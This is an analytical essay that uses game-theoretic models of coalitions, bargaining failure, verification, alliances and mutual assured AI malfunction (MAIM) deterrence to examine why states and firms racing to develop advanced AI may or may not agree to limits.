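A firm that leaves the cartel would get 53 points if the other two stayed together. But those two would get only 27 each by staying together and 30 each by competing, so they split up as well. The firm that left then also gets 30, less than the 40 it gave up. Each firm can foresee this, so the cartel holds. In the second example, the remaining two parties stay together because they prefer 10 points to nothing. Each party can therefore count on 80 by leaving. Keeping all three in would take 240 points, twice what they have, so the agreement fails.

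A party can gain very little by leaving an agreement. Vohra and Ray describe a case in which three identical countries control pollution. If one leaves, the other two continue on a smaller scale, so the country that left gains, but by less than 1% compared with an equal share of the full agreement. Its departure reduces the three countries' total payoff by about 11%. If the damage were much greater, the remaining pair might split up too, and that prospect would deter anyone from leaving.

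Inequality between the parties can also break an agreement. If one firm left a cartel of three identical firms, the other two would split up. Vohra and Ray then give the firms production costs of 1, 3 and 5 per unit. Any two of them would now stay together, because they can move all their production to the firm with lower costs and share the savings. A firm that left would therefore face a united rival, and the three firms would earn 64, 36 and about 21.8 respectively by leaving. The full cartel earns only 121, which is less than the 121.8 needed to give every firm as much as it would earn by leaving.

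### A race in which nobody wants to be left out

The example closest to competition in AI is a research race among three identical firms, where the first to succeed wins a prize and any group of firms can pool their budgets. When two firms pool their research, the third is less likely to win. It is therefore unattractive for a firm to leave a three-way agreement on its own, and the danger to the agreement is that two firms will leave together.

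Suppose three firms are pursuing a prize worth 100, lose almost nothing by waiting, and gain a strong advantage from pooling (4 on Vohra and Ray's scale). Under Vohra and Ray's formulas, each firm gets about 22 after research costs if all three compete. If two join forces, they get 36 each and the third gets 12. A consortium of all three has no rival, so it can spend very little on research and keep nearly the whole 100. An equal split would give each firm 33, and any two would leave to get 36 each. The consortium holds together by paying two members 36 each and the third 28, even though the firms are identical. The third accepts because it would get only 12 outside.

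The third firm would lose so much by being excluded that it accepts poor terms, and the full agreement survives. But the threat of two firms making a deal without the third changes the terms only if the advantage from pooling is above about 3.3 on the same scale, where two pooled budgets achieve nearly five times as much as they would without any gain from working together. Below that, the consortium divides the prize equally. An alliance of AI developers would need a comparable advantage to put the same pressure on an outsider, and they would not get it just by combining their chips.

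### Who proposes first

Bloch modelled coalition formation as a sequence of proposals. One party proposes a coalition, and the other members it names accept or refuse in turn. A party that refuses makes the next proposal. Once all the named parties accept, they can neither leave the coalition nor admit new members, and the remaining parties continue negotiating among themselves. A fixed rule determines how the members share their gains.

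Because nobody can reverse a decision, a party can gain by committing early to stay out. When Bloch applied the model to identical firms, he found that some would stay out until only just enough firms were left to form a profitable cartel. With 20 firms, three stay out and 17 join.

In their 1999 model, Ray and Vohra let the parties bargain over shares as well as membership. One of their examples, multiplied by 30, has the same numbers as the strong pair described above: the leader and the laggard can secure 90 together, all three parties can secure 120, and no other group can secure anything. The result depends on who makes the first offer. Suppose each round of delay removes a tenth of the value. If the third party goes first, it offers the other two 42.6 each, they accept, and it keeps 34.7. If the leader goes first, it makes a deal with the laggard alone, giving it 42.6 and keeping 47.4.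 The third party gets nothing, and the 30 points it would have added are lost.

The leader leaves the third party out because it would have to give that party more than the party adds to the agreement. By refusing an offer, the third party could become the next proposer and get 34.7 a round later, which is worth 31.3 now. The leader would therefore have to offer it 31.3 to join, but its joining adds only 30.

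Vohra and Ray's 2025 solution gives a different answer for the same numbers. All three parties sign and divide the points 45/37.5/37.5, with the 45 going to either the leader or the laggard. One of these two must get 45 because otherwise both would gain by leaving together. The other can get less because it then has nobody to leave with. Here the parties first try to reach an agreement that includes everyone, and they break up only if some group would do better by leaving. In the 1999 model, two parties can close a deal before the third has made an offer. How confident we can be that a full agreement will emerge therefore depends partly on whether everyone is present when the talks begin.

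Even that may not be enough when there are externalities. In *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997), negotiations do begin with all the parties together. Any group can leave for good and negotiate separately, with its members acting together but choosing independently of everyone else. A group that leaves must consider whether it will break up, and whether those it left behind will. Ray and Vohra proved that with at least three parties there are many situations in which every stable agreement is inefficient, and that small changes in the payoffs do not remove the problem. The problem does not arise with two parties in this model, because neither can leave with a partner or rely on others to stay together.

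The conclusion challenges the argument, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that parties with full information who can make binding agreements will realize every gain from cooperation. But the exact predictions vary with the rules. For a market of nine identical firms, the 1997 model allows a cartel of all nine, while the 1999 model predicts a cartel of eight with one firm outside.

### Known payoffs and binding promises

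Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, states the two main assumptions behind this work. The parties have complete information, so each knows what every possible agreement would be worth to the others, and they can make an agreement binding at no cost. Ray adopts these assumptions to show that talks can end inefficiently even when nobody is misinformed and nobody breaks a promise, though he does not believe that they hold everywhere.

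Both the 1997 and the 2025 models also assume that once a coalition forms, groups can split but cannot recruit from outside. If the leader and the laggard had left the third party out, the laggard could not then abandon the leader to join the third party. Governments can switch partners like this, and the opening example showed how offers to switch can keep a negotiation from settling.

Renegotiation might save some of the failed agreements. Ray and Vohra acknowledge in their 1999 paper that if the parties could reopen any binding agreement, the outcome should be efficient, because those who stayed could offer a departed party enough to return. But that party's bargaining strength comes from having left, and once it returns, another member could leave and demand the same treatment.

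Negotiators over AI have less certainty than the parties in these models. For example, estimates of how much China invests in AI conflict with one another. No court could force the United States or China to honour a side treaty either, so a partner that leaves the main talks for a promised 45 points may never receive them.

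## Why do parties refuse limits that would leave them all better off?

Even talks between two parties can fail without the known payoffs and binding promises that Ray assumed. Fearon uses an example to show why this is puzzling. Two parties must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31.

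The same arithmetic applies to a wasteful AI race. Suppose winning is worth 100 points, each side loses 10 by racing, and the laggard has a 40% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 30 to the laggard (40 minus 10) and 50 to the leader (60 minus 10). If they instead agreed to a limit and split the 100 points, both would gain from any deal that gave the laggard between 30 and 50. The bargaining range is 20 points wide because racing wastes 20 points.

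Fearon considers three reasons why parties might fail to reach such a deal. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, be unable to divide what they are bargaining over, or be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

### Strength that a party cannot prove

If the leader puts its chance of winning at 75% and the laggard puts its own at 50%, the leader will want at least 65 points and the laggard at least 40. That adds up to 105, more than the 100 available, so no division satisfies both. With combined racing costs of 20, the bargaining range disappears once the two estimates add up to more than 120%.

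Fearon argues that rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this suggests that each knows something the other doesn't. AI developers have a lot of private information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but will find it much harder to learn which algorithms it runs. Outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models in-house for longer.

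The parties could avoid a wasteful race by telling each other the truth about their chances of winning, but the desire for better terms gives them a reason to bluff. Suppose a leader and a laggard are dividing a prize worth 100, and the leader thinks the laggard is equally likely to have a 40% or a 15% chance of winning a race. Racing is worth 30 to the stronger kind of laggard and 5 to the weaker kind. If the leader makes a final offer of 30, either kind accepts and the leader keeps 70. If it offers 5, the weaker kind accepts and leaves it with 95, while the stronger kind races and leaves it with 50. The low offer brings the leader 72.5 on average, so the leader makes it despite the even chance of a race.

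A laggard with a 40% chance can't convince the leader by saying so, because a laggard with a 15% chance would make the same claim to get 30 points instead of 5. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had dismissed such warnings in advance as "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be convincing, a party has to do something that a weaker party would lose too much by imitating, and Fearon notes that such actions can themselves raise the risk of war.

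Sometimes a party cannot prove it has an advantage without losing it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its chief of staff put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty if Japan struck immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan could have corrected them only by explaining its plans, which would have helped Russia prepare. A party that was behind in AI but had found a much cheaper way to train models would face the same difficulty, because the leader could copy the method once it was revealed.

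Private information makes failure possible but not certain. In the example, whether a race follows depends on which kind of laggard the leader faces. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If leaders often misjudged their military chances for lack of information, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes persuade them that they are more likely to lose. Fearon acknowledged that he knew of no clear case in which this had happened.

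*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) adds that some conflicts continue long after both sides have learned what the other can do. In the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims. If parties negotiating over AI had shared reliable information for years and still refused a limit, a lack of information would be a poor explanation for their refusal.

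### A prize that only one side can have

A decisive lead in AI, large enough that nobody else could catch up or resist, might be impossible to share. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could prevent a deal, but doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible. One side can take the prize and pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia, or the parties can draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts among their families.

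Suppose the leader and the laggard held a draw for the decisive lead, with the same 60/40 odds as the race. The draw would be worth 60 to the leader and 40 to the laggard, 10 more for each than racing. But if the laggard lost, it would get nothing by honouring the result and could still expect 30 by racing. Powell concludes that an indivisible prize prevents agreement only when the parties cannot commit to accepting the outcome, so he treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem.

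### Promises that a stronger party would not keep

A *commitment problem* arises when a party cannot bind itself not to exploit a stronger position later. Suppose a pause would stop large training runs but not the construction of data centres, and the leader builds faster. By the end of the pause, the laggard's chance of winning a race would have fallen from 40% to 10%. The leader could then get 80 points by racing, so it would concede at most 20 of the 100 at stake. With the 5 points it would gain from the pause itself, the laggard would get at most 25. It would get 30 by racing now, so it refuses the pause, even though a lasting deal would save the two sides 20 points in racing costs.

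The leader could promise the laggard 35 points, but the promise would not be credible, because once the pause had strengthened the leader, it would get 80 by racing and only 65 by keeping its word. Even 25 is the most the laggard could expect, and only if the leader concedes as much as it can. If the two split the difference after the pause, the laggard would get 10 points then, or 15 in all.

| Laggard's chance after the pause | Leader's payoff from racing then | Most the leader would concede | Laggard's best total, with 5 from the pause | Can it beat racing now (30)? |
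|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 50 | 55 | Yes |
| 25% | 65 | 35 | 40 | Yes |
| 15% | 75 | 25 | 30 | No, it only equals it |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 25 | No |

Powell states the general condition. Bargaining fails when power shifts, from one period to the next, by more than the parties gain from agreeing. In symbols, it fails if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁(t) is what the rising party could secure at time t by fighting, or in this case by racing. M₁(t+1) is what it could secure one period later, and M₂(t) is what the other party could secure at time t. B is the total they could divide under a lasting agreement, and δ is the discount factor. In the example, the leader's payoff from racing rises from 50 to 80, the laggard's is 30 now, and B is 105 (the prize plus the 5 points from the pause). If neither side discounts the future, the left side is 30 and the right side is 25, so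 the talks fail. With a smaller shift in power, agreement becomes possible, though not certain.

Fearon emphasises that a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no attack. A leader could refuse a pause for the same reason, even if neither side misjudges the other or has bad intentions. If the leader expected the pause to cut its chance of winning from 60% to 20%, it could count on at most 35 points afterward, compared with 50 from racing now.

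Advanced AI could cause an unusually large shift in power. The LessWrong post gives a better-than-even chance that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold it to its earlier promises. That estimate is the writer's own guess, but the problem would exist at lower odds too. An article in War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were equally strong and equally vulnerable. A race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may not offer that basis for restraint.

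A limit can also fail because it rewards whoever breaks it first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose either AI power could raise its chance of winning by 12 percentage points by secretly breaking a limit. The laggard could then get 42 by cheating and the leader 62. These add up to 104, so any division of the 100 points would tempt at least one of them to cheat. Fearon doubts that such advantages often rule out peace by themselves, since Europe's powers had lived at peace before July 1914 with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage of striking first narrows the bargaining range and makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

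These examples treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a government may have interests of its own. Powell shows that a faction in power may reject a deal that is good for its country if winning a conflict would help it stay in office. Suppose the leader's government could get 60 points for its country by agreeing to a limit and 50 by racing, but expects a 50% chance of staying in office if it agrees and a 70% chance if it races. If it values only the benefits it would control in office, the limit is worth 30 points to it and racing is worth 35, so it prefers to race.

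### Changing the limit so that both sides accept it

Verification, or checking whether each party is complying, helps most with hidden information and secret violations. If inspectors could show the leader that the laggard really had a 40% chance, the leader would offer 30 points instead of 5 and avoid the race. But verification would not solve the problem with the pause in the table, because both sides already know all the numbers and the leader breaks no rule by driving a harder bargain once the pause has made it stronger.

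A limit that freezes the two sides' relative position could overcome that obstacle. If the pause also stopped data centre construction and kept the laggard's chance at 40%, the laggard could get up to 55 points. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss several such "balance of power guarantees", including caps on the compute used to train a model and on the total compute in each side's data centres. They warn that under a cap on training compute alone, the side with more total compute could still pull ahead by using AI systems to speed up research on algorithms.

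Leading states would prefer to promise less, such as only that their AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie think a laggard should be wary of that offer, because by the time an unforeseen weapon threatened its deterrent, the laggard might be too far behind to demand better terms. So it has a reason to press for a freeze while it still has leverage.

Dividing a large change into small steps can also help. Powell describes a result that Fearon proved in 1996 for states bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the states never fight, because they can keep adjusting the terms. Talks can break down if one concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts power sharply. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points in one side's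 chance of winning is sure to cause a war.

The leader and the laggard could apply this idea by dividing their pause into three stages. Each stage lowers the laggard's chance by 10 percentage points, and the leader hands over 11 points as the stage takes effect. After the first stage, the laggard has 11 points and could get 20 more by racing, for a total of 31. After the third, it has 33 and nothing to gain from racing. The laggard never does worse than the 30 it could have had at the start, and the leader ends up with 67 instead of 50. If one side cheats on the timing of an exchange, the other loses one stage's transfer rather than all three.

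Each instalment has to be something that the leader cannot take back and that does not make the laggard much more dangerous. Advanced chips might make it much more dangerous. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Aarne and Petrie suggest sharing trained models on chips held by the other state. That state could use the models privately, and the leader could not withdraw them. The hardware would keep anyone from copying the models or removing their safeguards.

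Such arrangements are easier to make early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after the arrival of human-level AI are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate research dramatically. In the example, too, the leader would concede up to 50 points before the pause but only 20 after it.

### Which agreement gives the first defector the smallest gain?

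Aarne and Petrie's report, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, examines a proposed security processor for AI chips. The processor could prove how a chip had been used and could block forbidden uses. States could base two kinds of agreement on it. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips would provide evidence of compliance and states would retaliate against violators. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves would block forbidden work, and no state could change the rules alone.

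Aarne and Petrie compare possible agreements by how small an advantage each would give the first side to break it. They assign a value of 1 to a working agreement and 0 to both losing the race and a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Let W be the value of winning, r the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if W × (1 − r) × q is greater than 1. If W is 1.5 and r is 10%, q must be more than 74%. Aarne and Petrie base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

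Aarne and Petrie judge that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset enforced by the chips themselves, although it is easier to leave. Once one side detects a violation, it can immediately drop the restrictions too, which keeps the defector's chance of winning close to 50%. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way around the rules could race ahead while the rules still blocked its rival's chips. The ruleset would be more stable if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but they do not consider that plausible at present. They also warn that if a verification-based agreement collapsed, both sides would have large amounts of unrestricted compute ready for a dangerous race.

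The 74% threshold depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to about 56%. A leader may also refuse to join. With the original values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would rather race, unless the laggard offered better terms or the leader put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. The model probably understates the appeal of racing, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI.

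### When inspection exposes a weakness

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a ban on deploying a weapon at military bases. To prove that it has no such weapons there, a state must disclose where the bases are, and its rival could target them in a later war.

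Inspections of AI facilities could do similar harm. If inspectors learned how to disable the laggard's data centres, its chance of winning a race might fall from 40% to 10%, as it did during the pause. Verification would then cause the shift in power that makes the laggard refuse. According to the LessWrong post, a country might also become more alarmed and more willing to fight after learning how far its rival had got.

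Monitoring also costs money. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if defending the status quo indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. In the AI example, the two sides would be better off racing if monitoring a limit and staying ready for its collapse cost them more than 20 points. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicts that states will accept less expensive checks for AI than for nuclear weapons because states have treated AI security as a lower priority, though this could change as the risks become more pressing.

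The main reply to Coe and Vaynman's objection is that inspectors do not need to see everything. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, the chips' owner would always know what it was proving and could refuse an unreasonable request. A biology laboratory, for example, might keep the subject of its research secret while proving that it was not using its data to train a powerful AI model. States have also balanced openness and secrecy before. Another article in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

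This reply works better for civilian data centres than for weapons. Aarne and Petrie leave open how a state could confirm that a rival's drone has a properly installed security processor without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

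## How do allies and threats of retaliation change what a state will accept?

In the race example, the laggard refuses any limit worth less than 30 points, because it can expect 30 from racing alone (a 40% chance of a prize worth 100, minus 10 in costs). An ally can raise this threshold. Suppose a third party with its own chips and engineers raises the laggard's chance of winning to 55% and covers 4 of its 10 points in costs, in return for a fifth of the prize. Racing is now worth 38 points to the laggard (55% of 80, minus 6), so it refuses any limit worth less than that. The ally can expect 7 points, and the leader's expected payoff from racing falls from 50 to 35.

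The laggard gains from the alliance only if the ally asks for no more than about a third of the prize. If the ally asked for half, racing together would be worth just 21.5 points to the laggard, and it would do better alone.

*Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) studies this trade-off between a better chance of winning and a smaller share of the prize. Identical contestants can form alliances, whose members divide the prize equally, and can share technology that lowers the cost of effort. Dollinger finds that no alliance lasts if the contestants cannot share technology. Suppose three contestants compete for a prize of 100. If all three ally, they have no rival and can stop spending on the contest, so each gets 33. But under Dollinger's formulas, when costs rise with the square of effort, a member that left to compete against the other two would win half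 the time and get 37.5 after costs. If the other two shut it out of their technology, it would win only a third of the time and get about 22, so it would stay.

That threat works only on a party that would compete hard after leaving. When costs rise in proportion to effort, some members of an alliance contribute nothing and lose nothing if the others withhold technology from them. A group of states that shared AI chips could therefore use the threat of expulsion to keep a serious developer from leaving, but not a member that left the work to others.

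### Allies that could find another partner

*Outside Options and Burden Sharing in Nonbinding Alliances* (Fang and Ramsay, 2010) examines how allies bargain over how to share the alliance's burdens when nothing forces an ally to stay. An earlier version, *The Dynamics of Alliances in Anarchy*, models two allies that can jointly produce something that benefits both.

Suppose a large state and a small one would each gain 100 points from a shared system for monitoring AI data centres. The system costs 110 points, so neither would build it alone. The large state offers to pay part of the cost. The small state can accept, wait for the large state to make one more offer, or pay to search for a new partner, whose offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

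The possibility of finding another partner makes the large state contribute a fairer share. If the small state had nowhere else to go, the large state would offer only 10 points, and the small state would give up 100 points for a benefit of 100. If the small state can search for another partner, and the search uses up 8 points, the large state offers 60. The small state could still search and take the better of the two offers, which would average 68 points, but the search would use up the extra 8. It therefore accepts 60 and comes out 50 points ahead.

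At first, the small state gets better terms as searching uses up fewer points. When a search uses up about 3 points, the large state offers 75. Just below that level, keeping the small state from searching would require such a high offer that the large state offers less and hopes the search goes badly. The alliance may then break up even though both members want the same thing, and this risk is greatest when a search uses up slightly less than 3 points. If searching uses up even fewer points, the large state's offer rises again and a break becomes less likely.

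The small state does better when it loses about 3 points by searching for another partner than when it can search without loss. Fang and Ramsay suggest this is one reason states invest in joint bases and joint planning, which make it harder to look for other partners. The advantage disappears if the shared project costs nearly as much as it is worth to the two allies together. In the model, the new partner's offer is random, whereas a real government would know it was bidding against an existing ally.

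A middle power that builds its AI industry around American chips may thus get better terms from Washington than one with no ties, provided it could still switch suppliers. Blankenship (2024) points out that when the United States asks allies to do more for themselves, it risks making them better able to defy it, and that the allies best placed to share its burdens are typically also those most able to manage without it. An ally that built its own frontier models at American urging would be more useful in a race with China, but it could also more easily join an agreement to limit AI that the United States opposed.

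### Allies that hold a partner back

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two fears that every ally has to balance. *Abandonment* means a partner leaves the alliance or fails to help when needed. *Entrapment* means a partner drags its ally into a conflict over interests the ally does not share. Measures against one tend to increase the other. A firm promise of support reassures a nervous partner, but it may also encourage that partner to take risks. A state that has promised its full support also has less to bargain with.

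The laggard's ally faces a dilemma. If it promises chips and engineers whatever happens, the laggard may hold out for terms the leader will never accept, which would draw the ally into a race it did not want. If it makes its help conditional, the laggard may strike a separate deal with the leader.

An ally can use the laggard's fear of abandonment to get it to settle. *To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds 2014) models a crisis between a challenger that makes a demand, a target, and the target's ally. The alliance affects both what the challenger demands and how the target responds. A target that values the alliance highly may follow its ally's advice to settle.

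Suppose the leader offers the laggard 28 points. The laggard could get 30 by racing, even without help, so it would normally refuse. But if its ally wants the deal and the laggard would lose trade and protection worth 5 points by defying it, racing is worth only 25 and the laggard accepts. An ally can therefore lower the minimum a state will accept, as well as raise it.

Fang, Johnson and Leeds also found support for this restraining effect in a statistical analysis of past disputes. Such evidence cannot fully separate the effect of an ally's advice from the effect of whatever made the two states allies, since cautious governments may choose cautious partners. The restraining effect also depends on the ally wanting a settlement. In the example, the laggard's ally expects 7 points from a race, so it has a reason to advise against any deal that gives the ally less.

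### Acting without the Security Council

Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, but a superpower may be able to act anyway, alone or with allies. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, uses a game-theoretic model to show that this ability helps the superpower reach agreements that other members would otherwise veto.

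The same logic could apply to inspections of AI data centres. Suppose the United States wants ten inspections a year, another permanent member wants two, and there are none at present. Each side loses a point for every inspection above or below the number it prefers. The other member would accept at most four, since four and zero are equally far from two.

Now suppose that the United States and its allies could impose ten inspections without the Council, by refusing to sell chips to anyone who kept inspectors out. The United States would lose 3 points by doing this. It would therefore accept any agreement on seven or more inspections, and the other member would prefer any number below ten to having ten imposed on it. The two can now agree on eight, which the other member would have vetoed before. Because the superpower loses something by acting without the Council, it has a reason to compromise,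 and Voeten finds that the agreements usually fall short of what it wants most.

Voeten shows that when the other members are unsure whether the superpower would really act, the uncertainty can lead to unilateral action that all the members would rather avoid. Suppose the other member thinks the United States is equally likely to lose 3 points or 9 by acting alone. If the United States would lose 9, it would settle for two inspections. By insisting on two, the other member loses nothing in that case and 8 points if the United States would lose only 3, an average of 4. By agreeing to seven, it would lose 5 for certain. It therefore insists on two, and half the time the United States imposes ten, although both would have preferred eight.

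In Voeten's model, one superpower has an outside option. In AI, China could also organise its own group of states, which would weaken an American threat to go ahead without China.

### Settling before a rival's alliance forms

As the earlier example of a harmful pact showed, a rival's possible alliance can make the other side keener to settle even as the rival demands more. In the race example, the leader's willingness to concede grows by more than the laggard's demands. If the laggard will team up with its ally as soon as the talks fail, the least it will accept rises from 30 points to 38. The most the leader will concede rises from 50 to 65, because it would get only 35 by racing against both.

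| Situation | Least the laggard will accept | Most the leader can concede to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| No ally is available | 30 | 50 |
| The alliance will form if talks fail | 38 | 65 |
| The alliance has already formed, and the ally must also agree | 38 | 58 |

The last row shows why the leader and the laggard might both want to settle before the alliance forms. Once it exists, the ally needs at least the 7 points it would get from racing, which the other two could otherwise have kept for themselves.

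The possible alliance makes the leader willing to concede more and the laggard demand more, so the bargaining range grows if the leader would lose more from the alliance than the laggard would gain. In this example the leader would lose 15 points and the laggard would gain 8, so the range grows from 20 points to 27. But suppose the ally fears the leader so much that it pays all of the laggard's racing costs and asks for none of the prize. Racing is then worth 55 to the laggard, 25 more than without an ally, while the leader still loses 15. The range shrinks to 10 points, between 55 and 65.

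The leader has a reason to settle early only if the deal prevents the alliance or ends an existing one, as the naval talks of 1921–22 ended the alliance between Britain and Japan. If the laggard could sign a limit and then join its ally anyway, the leader might prefer to race at once. Suppose the alliance will take a year to form, raise the laggard's chance of winning to 80%, and divide the prize and costs as before. Racing would then be worth 58 to the laggard and 12 to the ally, so the leader could expect to keep at most 30, compared with 50 from racing now.

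Benson and Smith (2021) observe that few shifts in power are as large as the formation or expansion of an alliance. The states an alliance targets often see it coming and may go to war to block it. A middle power that announced an AI alliance long before it took effect could therefore provoke the conflict the alliance was meant to prevent, especially if the middle power's help would be decisive.

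### Threats that make refusal more costly

An ally changes the terms of a deal mainly by improving a party's alternative to it, while a threat works by worsening the other side's alternative, as the chip embargo did in the earlier example of Nash's 1953 model.

Sabotage could have a much larger effect. Suppose the laggard threatens to disable the leader's AI projects if the leader refuses a limit, and that doing so would cut the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 30%. Racing would then be worth 20 points to the leader instead of 50. The laggard's chance would rise to 70%, making racing worth 60 points to it, or 40 if the leader's retaliation takes away 20. Splitting the gains from a deal equally would now give the leader 40 points and the laggard 60, instead of 60 and 40 without the threat.

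If retaliation would take 35 points from the laggard, sabotage would leave it with 25, less than the 30 it could get by racing. The threat of sabotage would still bring the laggard 52.5 points if it could commit in advance to carrying it out, as Nash's model requires. Otherwise the leader would ignore the threat.

A credible threat of sabotage can still fail to prevent a race. If a limit is worth 45 points to the leader, racing is worth 50, and sabotage would reduce that 50 to 20, the leader will accept the limit only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is more than one in six.

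### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on threats of this kind. They argue that if a state saw a rival bidding for sole control of the most powerful AI, it would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this, so none would make the attempt. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

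A state could respond to a rival's AI project with anything from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that AI projects are already vulnerable enough for states to deter each other this way, and that governments should make this deterrence more stable. They recommend that states tell each other which actions would provoke a response and keep data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

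MAIM would not require a treaty, but it could make one easier to reach, because a leading state that cannot win by racing has less reason to refuse a limit. MAIM is difficult to apply because it has to work against a secretive project at an uncertain stage of development, whereas nuclear deterrence usually concerns an attack that everyone would notice.

### Can states see the line in time?

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike a project that had not yet harmed anyone. The state would also have to judge when ordinary AI development had become a bid for dominance.

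In the example, the laggard gains 30 points from sabotage if the leader is making a real bid, and loses 20 to retaliation either way. If sabotaging an ordinary project brings no benefit, the laggard should act only when it believes the chance of a real bid is above two-thirds. A leader could therefore make a real bid without being attacked if it kept the laggard's estimate at 60%. A leader doing harmless research could also be attacked if its secrecy pushed the estimate to 70%. Both sides would benefit from reliable inspections, which would expose a real bid and protect a harmless project.

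In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, argued that states need a clear line early enough for rivals to notice a violation and respond. A line drawn at the final bid for dominance could come too late if AI systems were already improving their successors quickly.

This objection is hard to avoid, because a threat that once deterred the leader can stop working as its lead grows. Suppose the leader has advanced so far that racing is worth 80 points to it, and sabotage would still remove 30. Even if sabotage were certain, racing would leave the leader with 50 points, more than the 45 it gets from the limit.

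In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence does not require perfect information. The one-in-six threshold supports them, because the leader only has to believe that racing is too risky, not that its rival will discover every project. But their reply works best while the leader's expected gain from racing is small. It does less to answer MIRI's concern about a project that is already close to success.

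### Would they act, and would the conflict stay limited?

Whether a state would carry out its threat depends on what it expects to lose. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every kind of mental work, would let its owner dominate all other states. A government that believed this about a rival's project might accept severe retaliation to stop it.

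That belief makes the threat credible, but it also makes war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race and consider it particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. They also question whether the winner would be able to dominate its rivals completely. Governments that share this doubt have less reason to start a war over a data centre, so their threats to do so are less convincing.

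Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing and suggest that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the expected benefits at much lower risk. They therefore agree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states can influence whether a rival races, but they put more weight on cooperation.

The risk of escalation can keep the laggard's threat of sabotage from being credible, even if both sides want to avoid war. In the example, the laggard gains 30 points from sabotage and loses 20 from limited retaliation. If there were also a 10% chance of a wider war in which it would lose 200 points, its expected loss would double to 40, and it would not act. With these numbers, the threat stops being credible once the chance of a wider war exceeds 5%. The leader would fear such a war too, which might discourage it from retaliating, but neither side could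 be sure where the other would stop.

Nuclear powers have faced this uncertainty for decades, and it may have made them cautious. It is a particular problem for MAIM, because the doctrine calls for a state to take the first violent step. Clear agreements about proportionate responses would help, but if a state had promised never to go beyond minor interference, its rival might be able to repair the damage and carry on.

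### When a third party shelters the target

An ally could protect the leader's projects by hosting them on its own territory. To sabotage them, the laggard would then have to attack a state that might not be its enemy, and it would face retaliation from both the host and the leader. Against the leader alone, the laggard's threat is credible because sabotage would gain it 30 points and it would lose only 20 to retaliation. If the host's response took another 15 points, the laggard would lose 35 in total, and its threat would no longer be credible.

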